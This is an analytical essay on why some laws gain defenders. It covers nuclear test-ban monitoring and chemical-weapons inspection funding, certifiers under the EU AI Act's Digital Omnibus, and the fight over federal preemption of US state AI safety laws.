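After Congress stopped American nuclear tests in 1992, President Clinton offered the weapons laboratories a programme called stockpile stewardship. Instead of test explosions, they would use computer simulation and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion to maintain old warheads. Clinton promised about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. The money paid for some of the world's fastest computers and for the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, a laser as big as a sports stadium. The laboratory directors would also report every year on whether the stockpile needed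 a test, which gave them authority as well as money, and they agreed to support the ban.

The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds needed. By then, opponents were using stewardship as an argument against the treaty. The ignition laser was years late and over budget, and they asked why the country should give up tests before the replacement worked. The directors testified that they were confident in the programme but could not guarantee its success, an answer that was probably honest but did not help the treaty.

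Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, had anticipated the defeat two years earlier. They noted that no important industry would lobby for the test ban as CMA had for the chemical treaty, and they expected many Republicans who had voted for the chemical treaty to oppose the test ban. They also gave a reason unrelated to industry. Republican administrations had negotiated most of the chemical treaty, and President George H. W. Bush had signed it, but Reagan, Bush and the party's 1996 platform had all opposed a full test ban. The two votes therefore differed in more than whether an industry lobbied for the treaty.

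The bargain itself was also flawed because it gave the laboratories a stake in the moratorium and in their own budgets, but none in ratification. Chemical exporters could avoid the trade penalty only if the Senate ratified the chemical weapons treaty, but the laboratories got their computers and lasers because the United States had stopped testing, and the money continued after the test ban treaty failed.

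That stake may have helped the moratorium last. Year after year the directors have reported that the stockpile doesn't need a nuclear explosion, which makes it harder for a president to order one on technical grounds. Bunn and Rhinelander feared that the whole effort could collapse if the treaty stayed in limbo and a major power resumed testing. The treaty has stayed in limbo ever since, but the last confirmed nuclear explosion was North Korea's in September 2017.

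The moratorium is under more strain than before. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, though it said it would not test first. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to begin testing on an equal basis with other countries, and Putin asked his officials for proposals on a possible Russian test. Within days, Trump's energy secretary said the American tests would involve no nuclear explosion. Brandon Williams, Trump's nominee to run the agency that oversees the laboratories, had told senators in April that he would not advise explosive tests. Whether such advice restrained Trump is unknown, since he may never have meant a nuclear explosion.

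### A monitoring network that outgrew its treaty

The test ban cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and now Russia. The organisation preparing to enforce the ban has worked in Vienna since 1997 anyway. It runs a network that will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, and about nine in ten are already operating. Some stations record tremors in the ground, others record sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

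The nuclear test ban's monitoring network has also gained users whose work has little to do with nuclear weapons. Tsunami warning centres in more than a dozen countries receive its data within minutes of an earthquake. Scientists used it to track the radioactive release from Fukushima in 2011 and the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013, and biologists have found whale song in its underwater recordings. National institutes operate many of the stations, so seismologists around the world depend on the network for equipment and salaries.

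These users have a reason to defend the network, but the data would be just as useful to them without a test ban. Governments are probably more important users. The George W. Bush administration opposed the treaty and refused to pay for its planned on-site inspections, but kept paying for the monitoring stations. Some of these are in countries such as Russia and China, where the United States would have difficulty installing its own instruments. In 2018 the first Trump administration ruled out ratification but promised to keep supporting the network.

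The network matters politically because a government can't easily accuse another of testing without somebody checking the claim against its data. In February 2026 Under Secretary DiNanno said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Vienna organisation replied that its stations had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear weapon test, but it could not rule out an explosion too small for them to identify. It also could not send inspectors, because on-site inspections are not allowed until the treaty takes effect.

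### Nuclear inspectors and the limits of their authority

The oldest of these inspection professions is at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also in Vienna. The agency dates from 1957, but most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to checks. Its few hundred inspectors work much like auditors. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors count and weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs for traces of anything undeclared. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb before anyone could build it. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

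Nuclear inspection has its own instruments, laboratories and training, and each inspected country needs officials and plant staff who keep matching accounts. Inspectors have sometimes enlarged their own powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at a site they regularly visited. They had missed it because the rules confined them to declared material. Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up stronger methods, and in 1997 its governing board approved a model agreement giving inspectors wider access. But each government had to accept the agreement separately, and Iran has not ratified it.

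Inspectors can't stay where a government no longer wants them. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and again in 2009. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and the inspectors left the country. In March 2003 the IAEA's director reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded two weeks later.

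The OPCW has even less room to act by itself. Its head, Fernando Arias, reminded governments in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the secretariat cannot open an investigation on its own initiative and that only they can take decisive action over chemical attacks. Directors who offend a powerful member can lose their jobs. José Bustani, the first director, had just begun a second term when the United States called for his removal in 2002, citing mismanagement. Bustani attributed this to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the post back.

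Members can also reach the same end more quietly, through the budget. For over a decade they froze the OPCW's budget in cash terms while prices rose. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) describe an increase for 2024 and 2025 meant to repair the damage, but the next budget returned to the freeze. India (2025), in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, welcomed the renewed freeze but objected to cutting industry inspections from the pre-pandemic norm of 241 a year to 210.

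The United States, the largest contributor, then stopped paying in full. By September 2026 it owed $17 million for the year, under a budget it had voted for. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of the American arrears, and might have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria. A quarter is about €21 million, and the organisation's reserve is supposed to hold only €8 million to €9 million. The OPCW's new director, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. The OPCW may not be the only agency affected. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) says that two leading nonproliferation agencies face limits on American money, although the State Department had said that the agencies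 directly advance American security.

The OPCW's outside defenders asked for the money in September, when Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of chemical and biological weapons, and 18 other experts from across the political spectrum wrote to Secretary of State Rubio. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, prints the letter and suggests that the organisation had been caught up in general scepticism about international bodies. Koblentz (2026) made the case again in public that October, in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. When Deutsch reported two months after the letter, the United States had still not paid in full.

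The chemical industry calls itself a partner in the inspections as well as their subject (ICCA), and it would have good commercial reasons to object if the United States left the Convention. However, the trade penalty applies only to countries outside the treaty. A member that falls two full years behind on its dues loses its vote in the organisation, but its companies can keep exporting.

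## The EU AI Act and the firms that certify compliance

The inspectors in The Hague and Vienna work for organisations that governments fund, but the European Union relies mostly on private firms to check risky products. A company that makes pacemakers has to hire one of these firms, and can't sell the device until the firm certifies that it meets EU law. The firms are notified bodies, organisations that an EU member state has designated to assess products before sale. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends their work to some uses of artificial intelligence, so they stand to earn money from it.

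Their first chance to defend the Act came in November 2025, when the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It would postpone many of the Act's duties and drop others. Manufacturers asked for deeper cuts, while some certifiers opposed parts of the plan. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first large group of duties was due to start.

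### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, grading students and recognising people by their faces. Others are high-risk because they perform a safety function in a product, or are themselves a product, that needs outside assessment under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI Act applies directly to systems covered by the laws in Section A of that annex, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. It mostly doesn't apply to systems covered by the laws in Section B, such as those on cars and aircraft, and the Commission writes similar requirements into each sector's own rules.

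A company that develops a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check its training and testing data for errors and bias, document how it works, and make sure people can oversee it. The system must keep logs and be accurate and secure. The company also needs a quality management system and must watch for problems after the sale.

For most Annex III uses, the company checks its own compliance. According to the final text of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that can require assessment by a notified body. Even their makers may do their own assessments if they follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A firm that sells software for ranking CVs may therefore never need an outside assessment.

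AI in a regulated product is assessed under that product's own safety law. The medical device law usually requires a notified body to certify software that reads X-rays, and that body then checks the AI Act's requirements as well. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps that option only if it also follows standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

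Notified bodies do not check general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of these models have separate duties under the Act, and the Commission's AI Office supervises their compliance.

### Who receives the €600,000

In March 2026 nearly fifty trade associations, representing makers of cars, machines, medical devices and software among others, wrote to the EU's legislators about the cost of the Act. Their letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), estimates the initial cost to a small or medium-sized company at €600,000, enough to reduce its profit by 30 to 40 percent. A footnote attributes the high figure to more than €200,000 for outside certification, about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and 10 to 20 percent of managers' time.

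About half of the total is the €200,000 that goes to a certifier and the €100,000 that pays someone's salary. Part of the rest probably pays lawyers, consultants and testers. Only the managers' time is a loss to the company that provides no one else with income. Much of the spending that manufacturers complain about is therefore also income that might lead a compliance profession to defend the Act.

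The €200,000 figure comes from a study published by the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), whose members include many of the companies that would pay. The association's *Stellungnahme KIBV Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists complex conformity assessment among the Act's "disproportionate burdens". A company whose system needs only self-assessment would not owe the €200,000. Official estimates are also hard to use. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, says that the Commission's original impact assessment put the maximum cost at €10,000. The industry letter cites €319,000 from the same assessment, so the two figures must cover different things.

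The size of the market depends on how many systems will need a certifier, which is uncertain. If 1,000 systems did (an invented number), certifiers charging €200,000 for each would take in €200 million. Niestadt also reports the Commission's estimate that postponing the high-risk duties would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Some of that saving is managers' time, but much of it is income that certifiers, consultants and compliance staff would otherwise have earned.

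The Act also creates work for other groups. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have to write the harmonised standards, and the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) adds a request for standards that would let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and the product law that covers its goods together. In it, the Commission expected to need 53 full-time staff for the AI Office's new tasks.

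Lawyers earn money whenever the rules change, whether they become stricter or looser. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client note on the progress of the negotiations, advised companies to keep preparing for August 2026 in case the delay didn't pass in time, and listed twelve lawyers in ten countries as contacts. A firm like this benefits from complicated law, but it can also profit from an amendment that weakens the Act.

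### Too late to be ready

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III uses were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. Neither the standards nor the certifiers would be ready in time. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

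A certifier also needs a national authority to designate it. Governments had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported the certifiers' complaints about the delays. The German testing company DEKRA was one of the few certifiers to make visible progress. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes it as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems.

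If the duties had started on time, makers of biometric systems could not have assessed their own systems, because self-assessment depends on standards that did not exist. They would all have needed a notified body, and hardly any were available. Legislators therefore had a practical reason to delay the duties, regardless of what manufacturers told them. The European Parliament and Council cite the late standards and the late arrangements for assessment as reasons for the amendment.

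The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Like Social Security before its first pensions, the Act imposed costs before it had beneficiaries, and the delay extended that period. Certifiers were unprepared partly because governments had been slow to designate them. They now have to wait at least another year for the income that would repay their preparations, so they have less reason to hurry. American refrigeration equipment makers were in a much stronger position when the EPA relaxed its limits, because they had already built production lines and hired workers.

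An earlier start might not have been enough, however. The Act's duty to give staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy" had applied since February 2025, so firms that sold training already had customers. The Commission still proposed to drop the duty, and expected this to save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than the delay would. Consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities objected, though none of them sold training. The final text weakens the duty, so companies must support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

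### What one certifier asked for

BSI, the British Standards Institution, writes the United Kingdom's national standards and certifies products. It reaches the EU market through a notified body in Amsterdam. In its response to the Omnibus, BSI (2026) wrote that it was already investing in AI expertise and that uncertainty about the start dates would discourage such investment. The paper is also marketing, and ends with a link to a quote request form.

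| BSI's request | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Let certifiers test the data behind AI in Annex I products | Removed these tests | Kept them |
| Fixed start dates | Dates that could move, with latest dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed at those latest dates |
| No link between the dates and the standards | Duties start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are available | No link |
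| No change to Annex I | No move of product laws to Section B in this bill | Machinery moved to Section B, the other product laws stayed in Section A |
| A firm role in assessing systems built on general-purpose models | AI Office "may" use notified bodies | Commission "shall" use them, and providers pay them directly |
| A flexible deadline for certifiers to seek designation under the Act | 18 months | Existing certifiers must apply by 28 January 2028 |

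BSI got most of what it wanted, but that doesn't show it had much influence. Big technology companies also preferred fixed dates. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from an association of computer and internet firms, calls for more realistic deadlines, and Niestadt reports that the association proposed the two dates that became law. By April both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had rejected the link to standards. BSI's gain was also smaller than it looks in the table. Under the Commission's plan, the duties could have started earlier if the standards were ready, and certifiers would then have earned money sooner than the fixed dates allow.

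The role in assessing systems built on general-purpose models is also narrow. It covers only high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision that already need outside assessment, such as a biometric system whose maker also developed the underlying model. It does not cover the models themselves. There may be very few such systems. BSI had argued that the AI Office would need help with this technical work. The Commission had its own reason to hand the assessments over, because it was about to take on new tasks with limited staff.

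BSI was on the winning side of the dispute over Annex I. The Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A to Section B, as the industry letter had requested, but the Council's position did not include this. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but their disagreement over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In the end, only the machinery law moved to Section B, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to it by August 2028.

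Even so, the Omnibus reduces the work certifiers can expect from the products that stayed. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where a product law already protects people well enough that some of the AI Act's duties no longer apply.

Keeping dataset testing is the change that certifiers most likely brought about. The Commission had proposed to take this work away from them, and manufacturers had no obvious reason to want it back. BSI argued that without the tests, bias or gaps in the data might go undetected. Testing serves the Act's purpose of protecting people from faulty AI, and it is also a service BSI can sell. But the evidence that BSI's request changed the outcome is only circumstantial, because the legislators did not explain why they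 kept the tests, and consumer advocates would have welcomed them too.

### Certifiers with other priorities

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, was less concerned about Annex I than BSI. Its members assess medical devices whichever section the law is in. Team-NB said after the deal that keeping medical devices in Section A would not change the requirements for developers, but might force its members to seek a new designation. It expected designations to begin only in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate certifiers and then assess all the devices. It also complained that governments had left almost two years "largely unused".

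These certifiers were mainly worried about a bottleneck that manufacturers might blame on them. The new designation also costs them money. BSI wanted designation to be a simple extension of its existing approval, with a flexible deadline. The final text lets certifiers reuse documents and submit a single application where the product law allows one, but it keeps a deadline. Certifiers want the Act to apply to their customers, but both groups want less paperwork for themselves.

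They also depend on manufacturers for nearly all their income, which gives them a reason to avoid opposing manufacturers. The wider industry body, TIC Council (2025), represents more than 100 testing, inspection and certification organisations. It supported targeted simplification of the Act but objected in particular to the Commission's proposal to delete a registration requirement. Under the original Act, a company that decided its Annex III system was not high-risk, because it performed only a narrow or preparatory task, had to enter that system in a public EU database. Without this requirement, a company could exempt itself without anyone outside knowing.

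Many other groups, like the certifiers, wanted to keep the registration requirement. In February 2026 civil society organisations wrote to legislators to ask them to restore it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to its removal, as did the Standing Committee of European Doctors. In a joint opinion in January, the EU's data protection authorities also opposed the deletion, although they supported the Omnibus's general aim. The Parliament and the Council both reinstated the requirement, and the final text only shortens the form. Because so many groups made the same request, the certifiers' support may have added little.

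Most of these groups had defended people's rights against technology companies long before the AI Act, so the Act did not create their stake. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Paper*, for example, defends the Act and the EU's older data protection law on the same grounds. The data protection authorities do have an institutional interest, because they asked for a role in the AI Office's planned "sandbox", a supervised setting where companies can test new systems.

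### The August deadline

The amendment's legal form may explain the outcome better than lobbying does. The EPA relaxed its limits on refrigerants by itself, but the Commission could not relax the Act unless the Parliament and the Council agreed on the same text. If they had not finished by 2 August 2026, the original duties would have started, so anyone who held out for deeper cuts risked losing the delay.

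In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) complained of an "adopt now or lose the delay" dynamic and predicted a quick deal that would postpone the duties without fixing what manufacturers disliked. It asked for a separate bill containing only the delay, so that legislators could debate the rest without a deadline. The result was fairly close to the prediction. The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, while EU laws in the previous Parliament took about 20 months on average to negotiate.

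DIGITALEUROPE's preferred model was how the EU handled its sustainability laws, which require large companies to report on and limit the harm they do to people and the environment. In April 2025 the Parliament approved a delay to those laws within weeks of the proposal. Legislators then negotiated the substance separately, and by December they had agreed to exempt most of the companies that the reporting law would have covered. Accounting firms had expected to check those companies' reports, but their stake did not prevent the cuts. The Parliament and the Council had to agree on those changes too, yet the sustainability laws lost far more of their substance than the AI Act did. The comparison suggests that the deadline mattered more than having a profession with a stake in the law. It can't prove that combining the delay with the other amendments protected the AI Act, because it is only one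 case and the two sets of laws had different opponents.

The deadline doesn't explain why the machinery law moved and the medical device law stayed, or why the legislators kept dataset testing. Lobbying by certifiers, doctors or national governments could have decided these points. The deadline also protected the high-risk duties only on paper, because none of them had yet taken effect.

### The privacy profession

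The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a test of whether a compliance profession defends a law better once it has had time to grow. Since 2018 it has required public authorities, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The AI Act has no such post. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, the field's largest association, estimated in 2016 that the GDPR would require at least 28,000 officers in Europe. In 2019 it estimated that about 500,000 organisations there had registered one. Many organisations share an outside officer, so there are fewer officers than organisations, but the profession is still much bigger than AI certification.

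In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to amend the GDPR, in a companion bill to the AI Omnibus. Among other things, the bill would clarify when companies can share data after removing details that identify people. The European Commission (2026) describes the amendments as "targeted" and says they build on existing case law. Civil society organisations and trade unions had called for a halt to any reopening of the GDPR before the proposal came out. Privacy professionals were much less prominent in defending the law. Their main association calls itself policy-neutral, and many of its members work for companies that want the law relaxed.

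Privacy officers have been more willing to defend their own posts. German companies must appoint a privacy officer once they have a certain number of staff handling personal data. In 2019 parliament raised that number from 10 to 20, despite objections from the German officers' association.

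## US state AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so states have written most American rules on AI. Since 2025, President Trump, many Republicans in Congress and part of the AI industry have tried to override these rules through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of their proposals.

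A governor can defend a state's right to regulate AI without caring about any particular AI law, so support for that right doesn't show that the laws themselves have strong defenders. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature repealed the country's first broad AI law while Congress was still debating whether to override such laws.

### What the states have passed

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how industry lobbying also weakened SB 53 before Newsom signed it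 in September 2025.

California's SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials some power to check it. *Trust but Verify* (GovAI, 2026) describes this approach as a way to learn about the risks before regulating further. The law has been in force since January 2026, but it has gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that one incident outside its scope involved OpenAI. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the law, called the omission a mistake.

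Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that would largely align it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a third law on the same model in 2026, and it also takes effect in 2027.

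Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and required both developers and the businesses using their systems to guard against discrimination. Before the act took effect, the legislature postponed it once and then replaced it with a revised law, SB 26-189. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027, but Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against the original act.

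### Four attempts to override the states

| Attempt | Main backers | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, 2025 | House Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz, large technology companies | 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, state legislators, unions, child safety groups, musicians | Senate struck it out, July 2025 |
| Preemption in the annual defence bill, late 2025 | Trump, House Republican leaders | Attorneys general, state legislators, safety organisations | Republicans dropped it, December 2025 |
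| Executive order, December 2025 | Trump | Democratic state officials, some Republican governors | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Six House members from both parties | Safety organisations, unions, consumer advocates, House Democrats | Sponsors introduced part of it as a separate bill |

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. In the Senate, Cruz tied it to federal broadband money, so states could keep regulating AI only if they gave up the money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him but withdrew her support a day later. Her amendment to remove the whole provision passed by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for the amendment once he had clearly lost.

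By November, Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but gave up within weeks. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, called the measure controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

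Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband money again. A president can't override state laws by order, so the administration still needed Congress to do it. According to Biometric Update, the White House plan for a federal law would stop states from regulating AI development, which the plan calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection and decide how their own agencies use AI.

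In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that was the first preemption proposal in Congress to offer substantial safety rules in exchange. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, including for models they use only internally, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules.

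Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In July the draft's sponsors introduced its frontier safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress did not act on it before the November elections.

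### What the two camps spent

The moratorium's opponents won in July 2025, before either of the big AI political funds existed. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched the following month with about $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

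A network called Public First started a few months later to counter it, with significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The two networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Manhattan primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Sledge, working from federal election records, puts the total for the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side gained much.

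AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races over the election cycle, more than a quarter of it on that one primary. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most its affiliates spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost after her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

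This money is hard to divide among the four attempts because super PACs support candidates, not bills. There was also ordinary lobbying, and a late-2025 Forbes estimate put total spending on the fight over state AI rules at $150 million. Some of the most effective defenders probably spent very little. Forty attorneys general can sign a letter with only some staff time, and a senator has to take it seriously because each signer holds statewide office.

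### Which came first

The order of events is strong evidence that the frontier laws did not create this coalition. When the Senate voted in July 2025, Newsom had not signed SB 53, Hochul had not signed the RAISE Act, and Colorado's law had not taken effect. Nobody had yet complied with these laws or benefited from them. Attorneys general had been enforcing consumer law against technology companies for decades, and many who opposed the moratorium came from states without a major AI law. They had a stake in preserving their own authority. Unions and child safety groups had also distrusted the industry before these laws existed.

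Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, an older and much narrower state law, may have mattered in 2025. It protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Senator Blackburn worried that the moratorium would override it. Nashville's music industry had wanted that protection before the law existed, so the law did not create its interest. But the law gave an already organised lobby something specific to lose, and Blackburn was in a position to protect it. This is probably the best example of a state AI law helping to defeat preemption.

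The newer laws are now creating groups with a stake in them, starting with enforcement offices. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, and the office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). These officials owe their work to the Act, and unlike international inspectors, they belong to a government that can sue. But they arrived after all four preemption attempts had begun, so they can't be the reason the first ones failed.

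Firms that already comply with state AI laws have less reason to defend them than their compliance might suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that those that passed mirrored existing industry practice. American refrigerator makers had to build new production lines, but a developer that already published a safety framework voluntarily had to make no comparable investment, so it has little to lose if the law disappears. Anthropic, for example, had a safety policy years before SB 53 and endorsed the bill before it passed.

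These firms also have no particular reason to care whether a state or Congress writes the rule. A company that has adapted to California's requirements would like New York to copy them, but it would be at least as happy if Congress copied them and barred the other 49 states from writing their own. The preference for one known rule therefore protects the contents of SB 53 more than California's power to change them, and it may even be an argument for preemption.

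The laws' sponsors have gained the clearest political stake in them. Hochul publicises each step in setting up the oversight office. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, he accused many in Congress of being captive to special interests (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Politicians who can point to a law they passed will find it awkward to let Congress cancel it. But Wiener, Bores and their allies wanted AI regulation before they had a record to protect, and Bores's record also attracted an $8 million campaign against him. Passing such laws also helped their opponents organise, as the federal regulations that led to the Business Roundtable did in the 1970s.

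The state laws probably had their largest effect as templates for other laws. New York amended its law to resemble California's, Illinois copied both, and the June draft would have turned much the same duties into federal law. In 2025 the advocates of preemption had offered almost nothing in return for it. A year later the leading proposal offered a national version of the rules it would displace, plus audits and money for the government's AI testing centre. The existing laws gave the drafters something to copy and made it harder to defend preemption without replacement rules. But the drafters must also have learned from the earlier defeats that they needed to offer more, and AI models had become more dangerous in the meantime, so the state laws may explain only part of the change.

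### How Colorado lost its first law

Colorado passed its AI law more than a year before California passed SB 53, but the law had no dependable supporters by the time its opponents challenged it. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with a statement of reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They first delayed the start date from February to June 2026. xAI sued in April 2026, and the legislature's replacement became law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

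California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a handful of rich developers, whereas Colorado's law would have covered any sizeable business that used AI to screen applicants or set insurance terms, including banks, hospitals and employers across the state. Those businesses could anticipate the paperwork. Most of the people the law would have protected, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program, would never have known they had a claim, and none had used the law because it never took effect. Its benefit was therefore neither visible nor traceable, in Pierson's terms.

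The delay hurt the law, as delay may also have hurt the EU's certifiers. It gave opponents more time while the law still had no beneficiaries. It also left Colorado exposed to pressure from outside the state. Trump's executive order had singled out the law for criticism, and xAI's suit threatened a long court fight. Those pressures might have brought the law down even if it had been popular, so the evidence that a lack of defenders decided the outcome is weaker than the contrast with California suggests.

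Colorado has plainly retreated some distance in replacing its AI law, having twice postponed the compliance date and dropped much of the original text. But it still regulates automated decisions, and its attorney general held a hearing in October on detailed rules. Some observers don't regard the replacement as a defeat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the new law moves attention from the technology to its effects on people.

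None of the groups defending state authority had to treat Colorado's repeal of its AI law as a loss. Governors and attorneys general had been fighting for the state's right to decide, and the repeal was the state's own decision. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, found that a federal proposal in July still attacked the law, two months after its repeal.

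### A coalition that can block but not bargain

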